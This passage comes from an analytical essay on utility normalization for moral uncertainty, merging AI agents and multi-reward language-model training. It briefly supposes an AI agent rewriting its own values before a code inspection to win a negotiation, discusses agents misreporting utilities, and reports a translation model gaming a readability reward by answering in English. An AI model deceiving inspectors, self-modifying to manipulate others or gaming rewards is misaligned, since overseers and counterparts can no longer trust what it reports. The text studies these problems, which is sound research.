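*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* distinguishes three purposes a normalization might serve. It might state how utilities really compare, deliberately depart from the true comparison for the sake of fairness, or, if there is no true comparison, serve as a convention that lets people reach a decision. One can understand range voting in the third way. Each voter scores every candidate from, say, 0 to 10, and the highest total wins, but nobody has to believe that one voter's 10 means as much as another's.

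In the running example, range normalization gives an exchange rate *r* of 10 and picks B. If the scale is accurate, one thumbtack unit is worth ten paperclip units. If it is a correction for fairness, the true rate might be 3. A's true score would then be 60 and B's 42, so choosing B would lose 18 points, and someone would have to explain why fairness justifies that loss. If the scale is a convention, there are no true scores, so choosing B loses no true points.

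MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord don't choose among these purposes. They disagree with one another about whether equal influence bears on how theories truly compare, but they think it clearly matters for the other two purposes. *Moral Uncertainty*, which MacAskill and Ord wrote with Krister Bykvist, uses equal influence only to decide between theories that cannot be compared, and it rejects every attempt to infer true comparisons from a range or a variance.

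### Monsters and fanatics

The case for equal influence is strongest when one party would otherwise decide everything. An example is the utility monster, a person whose preferences are enormously stronger than anyone else's. Suppose the monster feels everything a thousand times as strongly as its 99 neighbours do. A night of loud music that would be worth 1 unit to an ordinary person is worth 1,000 to the monster, and it costs each neighbour 5 units of lost sleep. The true total favours the music by 1,000 to 495. If we rescale utilities so that everyone has the same range over all the things that could happen to them, the monster's gain counts as only 1 and the neighbours get their sleep. One can accept this correction and still grant that the monster enjoys the music more, since the idea behind it is that strong feelings shouldn't entitle one person to rule the other 99.

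Moral theories can dominate in the same way. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagine someone who is 99.9999% confident in utilitarianism. The remaining 0.0001% is in a near-absolutist theory, which forbids lying unless the lie brings a benefit as great as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. The natural way to compare the theories is to suppose that they agree about the value of a life and that the second adds an extremely strong reason not to lie. The expected loss from a lie is then

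0.000001 × 10¹⁰⁰ = 10⁹⁴ lives.

A lie that saved all eight billion people on Earth would be permissible only if the person's credence in the near-absolutist theory were below about one in 10⁹⁰.

Equal variances give a very different answer. Suppose that half of all options involve lying, as in one version of Sophie's case, and that the standard deviation of the utilitarian theory is a million lives. Lying then lowers utility by 2 normalized units on the near-absolutist theory, an expected loss of 0.000002. Each life saved is worth about 0.000001, so the person may lie to save three people.

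### What equal scaling hides

Equal influence looks attractive in the example of the monster's music partly because music is trivial. Suppose instead that two patients need the last dose of a painkiller. They are equally ill by their own standards, but one feels every pain and pleasure ten times as strongly as the other. Giving their utilities equal ranges makes their claims equal, so we could choose between them by flipping a coin. But if we knew that one of them was in ten times as much pain, the coin flip would be hard to justify.

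The same objection applies to theories. Sepielli's (2006) *Review of Ted Lockhart, Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* argued that Lockhart's equity principle is implausible because it treats theories equally even when they have different amounts of rightness at stake. *Moral Uncertainty* develops the point with the example of Abel, who doesn't know whether pleasure, achievement or both are valuable. He is sure that if both are, the pleasure from option A would be worth 100 and the achievement from option B 200. He uses the same values for the theories on which only one of them counts.

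Suppose Abel comes to think that either pleasure or achievement is valuable, but not both, with 60% credence in pleasure and 40% in achievement. A then has an expected value of 60 and B has 80, so he should choose B. If we give both theories the same range, each option scores 1 on one theory and 0 on the other, and A wins by 0.6 to 0.4. This result ignores the comparison Abel was sure of and relies on one he has no reason to believe.

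Beth considers the same three theories, but she is certain that pleasure and achievement would be incomparable if both were valuable. A normalization meant to state the truth would imply that they are comparable as long as only one of them is valuable. *Moral Uncertainty* counts this against such normalizations too. But Beth still has to choose between A and B, and a convention would help her do so. Her case is therefore an objection only to normalizations meant to state the truth, whereas Abel's is also an objection to those used as conventions, unless he has some reason to correct a comparison he accepts.

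Recording the stakes can have uncomfortable results. One form of utilitarianism counts only people who already exist, while total utilitarianism also counts everyone who might exist later. The obvious common scale gives existing people the same value on both. *Moral Uncertainty* puts the present population at 7 billion and suggests that the expected number of future people is at least in the tens of trillions. Even if the number is only ten trillion, and we can give one unit of well-being either to everyone now alive or to each of those future people, on this scale we should help the future people if our credence in total utilitarianism is above 0.07%.

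The book accepts this kind of result. A theory that implies more is at stake should get more weight, because expected value is meant to account for stakes as well as probabilities. This is a good reply if the theories really share a common scale. It doesn't help if they don't, because then no fact makes the stakes higher on one theory than on another.

### Stakes within a theory and between theories

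Greaves and Cotton-Barratt distinguish two ways for the stakes to be high. A choice can matter more according to one theory than according to another, a comparison that requires a common scale between the theories. A choice can also matter more than a typical choice does according to the same theory, and this comparison doesn't require a common scale between theories.

They describe a person who has 60% credence that eating meat is fine and 40% credence that it is as bad as cannibalism, and only slightly prefers the taste of meat. It might well be appropriate for this person to eat vegetables. Equal influence can support that verdict if we measure influence over all decisions, even though the verdict seems to require a comparison between the theories. Suppose both theories have the same total range, and that eating meat gains a thousandth of that range on the permissive theory and loses half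 of it on the strict one. The expected gain from eating meat is 0.6 × 0.001 = 0.0006, which is much smaller than the expected loss of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

Agents can therefore have equal influence overall but very unequal influence over a particular meal. Lockhart's principle rules this out because it equalizes the range in every situation separately. According to *Moral Uncertainty*, most of Sepielli's objections to the principle arise from that feature. One objection, in Sepielli (2013), *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories*, is that the ranking of two actions can depend on which other actions are available.

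Equal influence does rule out one theory having more at stake than another across all decisions together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give the example of Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects are not sentient. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time, more than a billion for every human being, so even a very small credence that they can suffer makes their suffering outweigh everything else. Heiyau therefore devotes almost all her time, money and energy to helping them. If she instead gave both views the same one-point range and had one-in-a-million credence in insect suffering, helping insects could be worth at most a millionth of a point to her, so she would do it only when almost nothing else was at stake.

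Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call behaviour like Heiyau's fanatical and find it at least arguably inappropriate, but they aren't sure that a good theory should rule it out. They cite Nick Beckstead's argument that any decision theory which avoids fanaticism must be timid, meaning that it must sometimes refuse an arbitrarily small reduction in the chance of a prize in return for an arbitrarily large increase in its size.

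*Moral Uncertainty* adds that fanaticism is a problem for decision theory in general. Someone who is certain of utilitarianism may feel bound to pursue a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives, and no exchange rate between theories would change that. This considerably weakens the near-absolutist example as an argument for equal influence. If tiny probabilities of enormous stakes should not control our decisions, we need a general rule for them, and that rule might also handle the near-absolutist theory without any rescaling.

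Bargaining limits fanaticism in another way. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a donor who is confident that the money should go to bed nets, which would save a child's life, but has slight credence in a religion on which saving a soul is astronomically more valuable. Their model divides the money among theories in proportion to the donor's credence in each, so a donor with 0.1% credence in the religion would spend 0.1% of the money on saving souls, however valuable a soul might be. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt conclude that Nash bargaining is somewhat more resistant to fanaticism than maximizing expected choice-worthiness, though not immune. They regard this resistance as the most plausible reason to resist the verdict against bargaining in their 2019 draft.

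### Persons, theories and merging agents

Most of these arguments were made about persons or moral theories, and merging agents differ from both.

| | Persons in a society | Moral theories | Merging agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can we be unfair to them? | Yes | No | Only if they have morally important interests |
| Can they refuse the result? | Rarely | No | Yes |
| Can they lie about their utilities? | Yes | No | Yes, unless others can inspect them |
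| Is one right and the others wrong? | No | Yes, at most one is right | No |
| What do the weights stand for? | Equal standing | Credence | Strength |

The argument against the utility monster relies on fairness, since its neighbours could justly complain about losing every dispute. Sepielli pointed out that a moral theory cannot be wronged in this way. *Moral Uncertainty* agrees that one might be "unfair" to Kantianism by believing in it too little, but not by letting other theories outweigh it when Kantianism itself implies that little is at stake.

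MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord also give a reason for equal influence that doesn't depend on fairness to theories. A method for handling moral uncertainty shouldn't generally recommend actions that are very bad according to a theory the person is very confident in. This is a concern for the person's own judgment, so Sepielli's point doesn't affect it. But it supports only a limit on how far improbable theories can override probable ones, not exactly equal influence for two theories with 50% credence each.

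The fact that one cannot be unfair to a theory is irrelevant to two agents that can refuse to merge. A paperclip maximizer can refuse even if it has no feelings and nobody can wrong it. Although a theory can't refuse anything, Kaczmarek and colleagues model theories as agents that are free to turn down a deal, which changes some verdicts.

One of their examples is George, who could spend his savings on his dream car or on saving a child's life. He is confident in common-sense morality, which permits either, but has some credence in a theory on which buying the car is seriously wrong. If he maximizes expected choice-worthiness, he must donate everything. Equal scaling doesn't change this, because common-sense morality rates the two options equally, so any difference between them on the other theory decides the outcome. If each theory instead controls its own share of the money, the representative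 of common-sense morality doesn't need to give up its share. With 10% credence in the demanding theory, George may donate 10% and put the rest towards the car.

Agents can refuse to merge, but that freedom doesn't justify giving them equal influence. It guarantees each agent only what it would get without merging, which equal scaling ignores. A stronger agent could also refuse because equal scaling gives it too little.

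A better argument for equal scaling in a merger is that it removes the simplest way to gain by lying. A utility monster, or someone pretending to be one, could say that everything matters to it a thousand times as much as to its neighbours. This claim has no effect if all utilities have the same range or variance, though an agent might still gain by misreporting which options it prefers and by how much. The argument applies to persons and to agents that can't inspect each other. It doesn't apply to moral theories because, as *Moral Uncertainty* notes, the decision-maker already knows what they imply, and a theory's stated and true rankings are the same.

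The argument for a scale that records how much each side has at stake is most convincing when the sides are moral theories. At most one of several rival theories is right, so a person who is unsure which has reason to guard against the worst mistakes. When an agent that wants paperclips merges with one that wants thumbtacks, neither is mistaken in what it wants, so there is no error to guard against. Kaczmarek and colleagues doubt that a morally uncertain person should look for the best gamble, and would prefer the best compromise between theories. Whether or not they are right about a single person, two merging agents are looking for a compromise.

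Gustafsson's objection to methods without a fixed exchange rate also depends on uncertainty about who is right, because the problem arises when a new argument changes the weights. Two agents that fix their weights when they sign an agreement don't face this problem. They could face it if they agreed to adjust the weights whenever they learned more about which of them would have won a war.

The meaning of the weights also affects the case for equal influence. Lockhart compared his principle to democratic elections, which count votes equally "regardless of any actual differences in preference intensity". Citizens get equal votes because they have equal standing. Theories have no such standing, so *Moral Uncertainty* compares them to voters whose votes are weighted by credence. We can still say that equally probable theories should have equal influence, but not because they have equal standing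 as citizens do.

In a merger, the weights reflect the agents' strength, whether or not they deserve it. If the agents discovered that a true exchange rate existed and was 3, A would have the higher true score, but the thumbtack agent would have no reason to give way, because it cares only about thumbtacks, not the total. Likewise, a true rate of 10 would give the paperclip agent no reason to give way. An outsider who cared about the welfare of both agents might want the scale to match the true rate or adjust it for fairness. For the agents themselves, a scale can only be a convention, and each would check how well it does under a proposed convention before agreeing that the convention is fair. Equal ranges lead to B and equal variances lead to A, so the agents would probably disagree about which of the two gives them equal influence.

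## Whether rivals would accept the result and report honestly

An agent deciding whether to merge would first compare the proposed result with what it expects to get if it refuses. Suppose again that a war would give the paperclip agent an expected 60 and the thumbtack agent an expected 3. Range normalization picks B, which gives the paperclip agent only 50. Variance normalization picks A, which gives the thumbtack agent nothing. Each scale leaves one agent worse off than a war would, so that agent should refuse to merge.

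No other exchange rate solves the problem, because every rate leads to either A or B, except the one at which A and B tie. Both agents would prefer some lotteries between A and B to a war, but a weighted sum of their utilities never ranks a lottery above the better of its two options.

### A compromise that costs one side

Treutlein makes the same point against variance normalization with a smaller example. Two players each have a usual action, which they would take without any compromise, and an alternative.

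| Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 1's utility | Player 2's utility | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | Usual | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Usual | Alternative | −3 | −1 | −4 |
| Alternative | Usual | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| Alternative | Alternative | −4 | 2 | −2 |

If we count the four outcomes equally, both players' utilities have a variance of 2.5, so they are already on the same scale. The sum is highest when player 1 alone switches to the alternative. Player 1 then drops from 0 to −1 and gets nothing in return.

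The example is an equally strong objection to the other scales. Player 2's four utilities are player 1's with 3 added, in a different order, so equalizing ranges or mean absolute differences gives the same result. No agreement could help player 1, because player 2's usual action is already the one player 1 prefers. A method that respects fallbacks would leave both players at 0. The total would be 2 points lower, which might matter to someone who cared about the total but gives player 1 no reason to object.

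Treutlein was responding to a proposal for agents who never meet. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld argues that agents who reason alike can still cooperate, since each one's decision to help is evidence that the others will help too. Under this proposal, they should all maximize the same weighted sum of their utilities, with weights that give everyone the same expected gain from the compromise. Oesterheld calls variance normalization a "promising line of research" for finding such weights, a weaker endorsement than Treutlein's reply might suggest.

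Oesterheld rejected range normalization because some agents would have no reason to accept it. If a millionaire and a beggar merge their goals with equal weight, the millionaire gives up half her resources for very little in return. Oesterheld also objected that equal ranges favour an agent that only sorts states into good and bad. Variance normalization reduces that imbalance, but it still gives the millionaire no reason to accept, because an agent's variance over a shared set of options doesn't depend on what the agent owns.

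Oesterheld and Treutlein apply the same test, and neither scale is sure to pass it. Requiring equal gains also takes a common unit, as Oesterheld admits. But choosing that unit badly would only divide the gains unevenly, whereas a poor scale for the sum can leave one agent worse off.

Sometimes no weights give everyone a gain. Oesterheld suspects that such weights exist only if each agent's expected utility changes continuously with the weights. In the running example, it jumps as the rate passes 7.5. The paperclip agent's utility falls from 100 to 50 and the thumbtack agent's rises from 0 to 10, skipping the values that both would accept.

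### Repairs and their costs

The agents could maximize the sum only over outcomes that leave neither of them below its fallback. In the running example, these include the lotteries that select B with a probability between 0.3 and 0.8, and A otherwise. Range normalization then sets the probability at 0.8, which gives the paperclip agent 60, its fallback, and the thumbtack agent 8. Variance normalization sets it at 0.3, which gives the paperclip agent 85 and the thumbtack agent 3, its fallback. Both agents can now sign, but one of them gains nothing by doing so. The exchange rate also matters much less than before, because every rate above 7.5 leads to the first lottery and every rate below it to the second, and the fallbacks set the probabilities in both.

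That makes threats worthwhile. If the thumbtack agent could make war so destructive that the paperclip agent expected only 50 from it, the restricted sum under range normalization would select B with certainty. Bargaining solutions have the same weakness. Treutlein discusses a version of the Nash solution in which the agents choose their threats strategically, and shows that it can give worse results than an equilibrium without bargaining. An unrestricted sum ignores fallbacks, so threats can't influence it, which is an advantage of normalizing.

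With three or more agents, a group can also leave together. Treutlein shows that the Nash solution gives every agent at least its fallback but sometimes gives such a group less than its members could secure by working together without the others.

Another fix is to agree on the scale before anyone knows who will benefit. In Oesterheld's example, two agents will each control a distant cake machine. Agent 1 values a slice of strawberry cake at 2 and a slice of vanilla at 1, and agent 2 has the opposite tastes. Each will be able to send itself some cake or send the other agent 20% more, say 10 slices or 12. They will learn tomorrow which flavour the machines make. Suppose it is vanilla.

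1. Without a compromise, each agent sends itself 10 slices, and their utilities are 10 and 20.
2. If they agreed today to maximize the plain sum, all 22 slices go to agent 2, and their utilities are 0 and 44.
3. If they wait until tomorrow and then rescale so that a slice of vanilla counts equally for both, each sends 12 slices to the other, and their utilities are 12 and 24.

Strawberry would reverse the two agents' positions. If the flavours are equally likely, each agent can expect 15 without a compromise, 18 from agreeing tomorrow and 22 from agreeing today. Agreeing today is best for both, but one of them will later regret signing, so the agreement must be binding.

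Treutlein replies that even agents with very little information have some beliefs about whether a deal will benefit them, and will stay out if they expect a loss. The cake agents don't expect a loss because they are in symmetrical positions today. The paperclip and thumbtack agents already know their utilities and their fallbacks, so it is too late for them to agree without that knowledge.

### What an agent gains by lying

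So far, each agent has known the other's true utilities. If they rely on each other's reports instead, an agent still gains nothing by multiplying all its utilities by ten, but it can gain by changing their relative sizes. The table shows what one agent can achieve with a false report while the other is honest.

| Method | Honest result | False report | New result | Honest agent gets | Its fallback |
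|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | B | Paperclip agent reports its 50s as 0 | A | 0 | 3 |
| Variance | A | Thumbtack agent reports 10 for B alone | B | 50 | 60 |
| Nash bargaining | B with probability 0.55 | Paperclip agent reports its 50s as 20 | B with probability 0.40 | 4 | 3 |

Under range normalization, the paperclip agent falsely reports that B is as bad as its worst option. Its reported range is still 100, so the exchange rate remains 10, but B now scores 0.40 and A scores 0.60. The thumbtack agent can't counter this by lying too, because it already puts B at the top of its scale and A at the bottom.

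Under variance normalization, the thumbtack agent hides that it likes C, D and H. This lowers its standard deviation from 5 to about 3.31 and raises *r* from 5 to about 7.56, just enough for B to win by 60.2 to 60. If the agent lied more boldly and reported 10 for B, 0 for A and 5 for everything else, *r* would rise to 10.

False reports also change the Nash solution, but it never leaves an honest agent below its fallback. The paperclip agent's lie raises its true expected utility from 72.5 to 80, and the thumbtack agent still does better than in a war. An agent can also lie about its fallback. If the paperclip agent claims 70 instead of 60, its expected utility rises to 77.5. But if both agents overstate their fallbacks, they can end up in a war that neither wants. For example, if the paperclip agent claims 75 and the thumbtack agent claims 6, no lottery seems acceptable to both.

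Agents can manipulate Armstrong's random dictator scale, which measures the distance from an agent's expected utility in a draw to its best outcome, in a different way. The discussion of *best utility normalisation method to date* notes that an agent might submit a false choice to the draw to worsen the others' scales. Suppose each agent is equally likely to win the draw, and the thumbtack agent says that it would pick H if it won. This doesn't lower its own utility, since it likes H as much as B, but the paperclip agent's expected utility falls from 75 to 50. The distance to the paperclip agent's best outcome doubles, *r* rises from 5 to 10, and the merged agent switches from A to B.

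### When both sides lie

If both agents can lie, the choice between equal ranges and equal variances doesn't change the outcome in the running example. Suppose the paperclip agent reports 100 for A and 0 for everything else. Under range normalization, A then scores at least 0.6, and no other option can score more than 0.4. Under variance normalization, this report puts A about 3.02 units above every other option, or 1.81 after weighting. The thumbtack agent can put at most 4 units between A and any option it prefers, which is 1.6 after weighting. The paperclip agent can therefore get A chosen under either scale, whatever the other agent reports. The thumbtack agent can work this out in advance and would rather fight than merge.

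Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, find a similar result for a proposed method for teaching driverless cars whom to spare in a crash. The method represents each person's preferences as a list of numbers, one for each feature of a possible accident, and averages the lists. Feffer and colleagues study a population of two groups whose reported lists must have the same geometric length. This amounts to equal variance because they assume that accidents vary equally in every direction.

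Suppose the larger group is 60% of the population and the two lists are at right angles. If both groups are honest, the smaller one wins about 37% of the disputed cases, slightly less than its share of the population. But if the larger group knows the other's report, it can tilt its own in the opposite direction until the average matches its true preferences. The smaller group may then change its report too, and the two may never stop adjusting. Feffer and colleagues prove that if they do reach a point where neither can gain by changing its report, the larger group wins every dispute.

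Lying does less damage when there are goods to divide. In *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism*, Sobel lets agents report any utility functions that rise with diminishing returns, then divides the goods to maximize the sum of the range-normalized reports. One possible equilibrium is the division the agents would reach by trading in a market with equal incomes. Under some conditions, divisions of this kind are the only equilibria without randomization. The agents still lie, but the stronger one doesn't take everything, perhaps because goods can be shared in many ways, while the choice between A and B has only two serious candidates.

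### Does variance normalization discourage exaggeration?

Owen Cotton-Barratt argued that variance normalization gives voters no reason to exaggerate if they share the same beliefs about how probable the outcomes are. The earlier argument about voting power helps to explain why. A small weight reverses the ranking of two options with a probability proportional to the *reported* difference between them, but the agent's gain from a reversal is the *true* difference. If every pair is equally likely to matter, the expected benefit of a report is proportional to its covariance with the true utilities:

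covariance = correlation × (standard deviation of report) × (standard deviation of true utilities).

Variance normalization fixes the standard deviation of an agent's reported utilities at 1. The agent can then change only the correlation between its reported and true utilities, which is highest when the report is honest. Range normalization doesn't fix the standard deviation, so an agent can increase its influence by reporting utilities closer to the extremes.

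Suppose three equally probable options are worth 10, 7 and 1 to an agent. If reports are scaled to have equal ranges, an honest report has a covariance of 1.56 with the agent's true utilities, and claiming that the second option is as good as the first raises this to 1.67. If reports are scaled to have equal variances, the same lie lowers the covariance from 3.74 to 3.54. In a large election with range voting, a voter usually does best to give every candidate either the top or the bottom score, so the method becomes approval voting, where voters approve or disapprove of each candidate.

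The thumbtack agent's lie succeeds under variance normalization because the agent knows that only A and B can win, so it can ignore the other pairs and put all its variance on the difference between A and B. The voting theorist Jameson Quinn objected to Cotton-Barratt's claim, arguing that real voters don't share beliefs about the outcome and that variance normalization then encourages a particularly bad form of strategic voting. Quinn also doubted that resistance to strategy should be the final test of a voting method, since what matters in the end is how good the results are.

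The running example shows how bad the effects of misreporting could be. Suppose the two agents have equal weights and each reports the widest gap it can between A and B. The paperclip agent reports 100 for A, 0 for B and 50 for the rest, and the thumbtack agent reports 10 for B, 0 for A and 5 for the rest. After variance normalization, all eight options have the same merged score, so the successor might pick E, which could never win if both agents were honest.

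*A voting theory primer for rationalists* illustrates this danger with an imagined argument between two eighteenth-century theorists. Borda wants voters to rank the candidates, who then get points based on their rank. Condorcet answers that everyone will put a hopeless candidate second to keep points from a serious rival, so that candidate could win because everyone thought they had no chance. Borda protests that his method is meant for honest men.

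### No complete cure

Armstrong states that any rule of this kind, whether a bargaining solution or a fixed scale, is open to lying if it always reaches a Pareto optimal result, unless it lets one agent dictate. For ballots that only rank the options, the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem essentially rules out any reasonable method under which voters never gain by lying. Halpern, Li and Procaccia report in *Strategyproof Voting under Correlated Beliefs* (2023) that the problem remains even if the method only has to keep voters from expecting to gain by lying when they believe that the other rankings are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Cotton-Barratt's more hopeful result concerns voters who also report how strong their preferences are and have no idea which options are in contention.

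Drawing lots for who decides rewards honesty, because the winner gets the option it asked for. With odds of 60-40, both agents would also accept the lottery here, because their expected utilities of 80 and 4 are above their fallbacks. It avoids Armstrong's result only because it sometimes misses a compromise that both agents would prefer. Feffer and colleagues note that Allan Gibbard, who proved some of the main theorems about such lotteries, still called them "unattractive".

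Two AI systems might be able to prevent false reports by inspecting each other's code. But under range normalization, the paperclip agent could rewrite itself before the inspection so that it really valued B no more than H. This would serve its present values, since the successor would then pick A. The thumbtack agent would need to know what its rival had wanted before negotiations began, and the rival's current code might not reveal that.

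## Normalized objectives in machine learning systems

Engineers already train systems on several objectives measured in different units. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as it can. A designer who wants two things from the system must set an exchange rate between the two rewards, explicitly or by default. Several groups have tried using variance normalization to set this rate, and their experiments show how it behaves when a learning system depends on it.

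### Trolley problems in a small grid

In an early attempt, *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) trained agents that divide their credence between utilitarianism and deontology. The agent moves around a grid while a runaway trolley heads for X people. If the agent reaches a switch in time, the trolley hits one bystander instead. Under utilitarianism, the two outcomes score −X and −1. Under deontology, which here counts only harm the agent causes, they score 0 and −1.

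In the first method, variance voting, the agent estimates how much choice-worthiness each move will lead to under each theory. It normalizes these estimates by their variance and makes the move with the highest credence-weighted sum. The scale is broad because the variance is an average over all the situations the agent meets, with anywhere from 1 to 10 people on the track. The stakes therefore matter even in a choice between two options, and the agent needs less credence in utilitarianism to pull the switch when more people are on the track.

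Variance voting also produced compromises. In one task, the agent could push a large man in front of the trolley (−1 for utilitarianism, −4 for deontology), divert it towards two people (−2 and −1), or do nothing and let X people die (−X and 0). When its credences in the two theories were similar, the agent diverted the trolley, although that option didn't score highest under either theory.

The method failed when Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" option, worth −300 to utilitarianism and −10 to deontology. The agent never chose it, but in many cases it stopped pulling the switch. We can estimate the effect by treating each episode as a single choice. Without the doomsday option, the standard deviations are about 2.6 for utilitarianism and 0.5 for deontology. With ten people on the track, the agent pulls the switch if its credence in utilitarianism is above about 37%. Adding the option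 raises the standard deviations to about 140 and 4.5, and the threshold to about 78%. Deleting options that every theory rejects would help, but Ecoffet and Lehman point out that a third theory that ranked doomsday highly would bring the option back, even if the agent gave that theory a tiny credence.

A further problem for learning agents is that the scale depends on the situations they meet, which depend on their own behaviour. Ecoffet and Lehman construct a case in which two equally probable theories disagree about the first move. Each move leads to a second choice that matters more under the theory that favours that move. Making the move therefore raises that theory's variance and shrinks its votes, so the agent switches to the other move. The same then happens to the other theory, and the agent alternates forever. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest that an agent able to choose at random could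 settle on making each move half the time.

Their second method, Nash voting, is named after Nash equilibrium and is not the Nash bargaining solution. Each theory has a budget of votes for the episode and its own learner, which decides how to cast them. The doomsday option did not affect this method. But in the basic trolley problem each learner cast all its votes for its theory's favourite option, so the more probable theory won regardless of X, and the agent almost never compromised. Training was also often unstable. When each episode contained two trolley problems and the learners did not know how many people the second would involve, they saved some votes for it, and the outcome began to depend on the stakes.

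Ecoffet and Lehman show that, under some simplifying assumptions, Nash voting becomes variance voting if votes have a quadratic cost and each vote must be a rescaled copy of the theory's true preferences. A designer can impose honest votes because the program computes each theory's preferences itself, but can't guarantee honesty from rivals that report their own. The experiments were very small, with a single training run for each setting.

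### Normalizing before or after the sum

The same choice of scale arises in training language models. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model write several responses to one prompt and gives each an "advantage", which measures how much better or worse it is than the rest of its group. Training then makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. With several rewards, there are two ways to compute the advantage.

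1. Sum, then normalize: add up each response's rewards, subtract the group's average total, and divide by the standard deviation of the totals.
2. Normalize, then sum: for each reward separately, subtract the group's average and divide by that reward's standard deviation. Then add up the results.

Suppose a model writes four responses, which we score 0 or 1 for correctness and 0 to 10 for readability.

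| Response | Correctness | Readability | Total | Sum, then normalize | Normalize, then sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.89 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.10 | −1.58 |
| 4 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.42 |

Summing the rewards before normalizing discourages the only correct response, while normalizing each reward first encourages that response most. Dividing the summed rewards by a single number leaves a point of correctness worth one point of readability. Dividing each reward by its own standard deviation (0.43 for correctness and 5 for readability) makes it worth about 11.5. The latter method is variance normalization with the four responses as the option set.

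In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) found this problem in translation. They rewarded models for accuracy and readability, and the readability scores varied more. When they summed the rewards before normalizing, one model translating into Japanese learned to write simple English instead, which scored 0.99 for readability. In translation into Chinese, the share of outputs in another language rose from 14.7% before training to 68.7%. When they normalized each reward before summing, the share fell to 5.6%. They also prove that if the rewards are uncorrelated, normalizing first gives each the same correlation with the advantage, which is one way to define equal influence.

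Two of their other results suggest that normalizing within each group was not essential. A heavy penalty for writing in the wrong language cut the share to 1.2% even when they summed before normalizing. Fixed scales, computed once from older data, also prevented the problem in Japanese and worked almost as well as recomputing the scale for every group.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives a different reason to normalize each reward before summing. In an example with two responses and two rewards, where each reward is 0 or 1 and one response earns neither, summing first gives the other response an advantage of 0.71 whether it earns one reward or both. Normalizing first gives it 0.71 for one and 1.41 for both. (These figures use the sample standard deviation, which divides by *n* − 1.) *BalCapRL* (2026) proves more generally that summing first ignores any difference between responses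 with the same total. But a weighted sum is supposed to ignore those differences. If the exchange rate between the rewards is right, two responses with the same total are equally good, and a method that prefers one of them is using a different rate.

The measured effects are mixed. In Liu and colleagues' tests, a model with 1.5 billion parameters learned to use software tools with 32.8% accuracy when they normalized the rewards before summing them, and 30.2% when they summed first. They rewarded another small model for correct answers and for staying under a length limit. On a hard mathematics test, it scored 29.4% when they normalized first and 23.1% when they summed first. It had scored 29.8% before training, so normalizing first mainly preserved its accuracy while making its answers shorter.

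Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026) compared more methods in *DVAO*. GDPO normalizes each reward, sums the results, and then normalizes again across the whole training batch, so they also tested a version without this last step. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| Method | Mathematics, 4B model | Mathematics, 8B model | Tool use, 3B model | Tool use, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.8 | 33.3 | 36.1 | 47.8 |
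| Sum, then normalize | 39.0 | 46.3 | 51.0 | 58.4 |
| Normalize, then sum | 38.8 | 45.4 | 53.5 | 44.3 |
| GDPO | 13.4 | 14.7 | 52.7 | 60.1 |
| DVAO | 42.2 | 47.5 | 56.7 | 63.0 |

On the mathematics tasks, the order of summing and normalizing made little difference, but GDPO's extra step coincided with a collapse in accuracy. Models trained with that step kept almost every answer under the length limit but got most of them wrong. With the larger tool-use model, GDPO did well, while the version without the extra step did worse than the untrained model. These differences seem to depend more on details of the training than on the choice of exchange rate between objectives.

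DVAO, the method that Jiang and colleagues propose, did best in all four tests. It normalizes each reward and then weights it by its standard deviation. But the multiplication cancels the division:

weight × standard deviation × (reward − average) / standard deviation = weight × (reward − average).

DVAO keeps the original exchange rate between rewards within each group and changes only the overall size of the advantages, so its success is not evidence for giving rewards equal variances.

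### Objectives that are nearly satisfied

Scaling objectives to equal variance can also give a lot of influence to an objective the system has almost achieved. Suppose that 15 of 16 responses meet a length limit and half of the 16 are correct. The one long response is 3.9 standard deviations below average for length. If it is correct, its advantage is 1 − 3.9 = −2.9, while a short, wrong response gets −1 + 0.3 = −0.7. Training would discourage the long, correct response about four times as strongly as each short, wrong one.

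Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, reduce an objective's weight as its average reward approaches the maximum. In the simplest version, they multiply the weight by the share of the reward still to be gained. In this example, that share is 1/16 for length and 1/2 for correctness. The new weights change the long response's advantage to about 0.26 and a short, wrong response's to about −0.48. Their method beat GDPO on correctness in 12 of 15 comparisons. Dividing by a small spread also amplifies noise, as *RAGEN-2* (2026) shows for training on a single reward.

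Weights don't reliably correct for this. When Liu and colleagues reduced the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5, the share of overlong answers hardly changed, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. Under GDPO, this raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the hard mathematics test from 53.1% to 57.7%, although overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, also recommends making secondary rewards depend on correctness. None of its four GDPO variants beat the existing method, but one crashed or became unstable and another ran out of memory, so this is weak evidence against normalizing.

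A designer can make one reward depend on another, though this gives up equal influence. The designer chooses the rewards and their scales, then judges the result by a standard such as accuracy. Unlike a rival agent, a length reward has no fallback and cannot refuse to take part. These experiments therefore show how a scale affects a system's behaviour, but they cannot show that two rivals would agree to it. The thumbtack agent, for example, would be unlikely to accept a rule under which thumbtacks count only once there are enough paperclips.

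### Utilities fitted to a language model's choices

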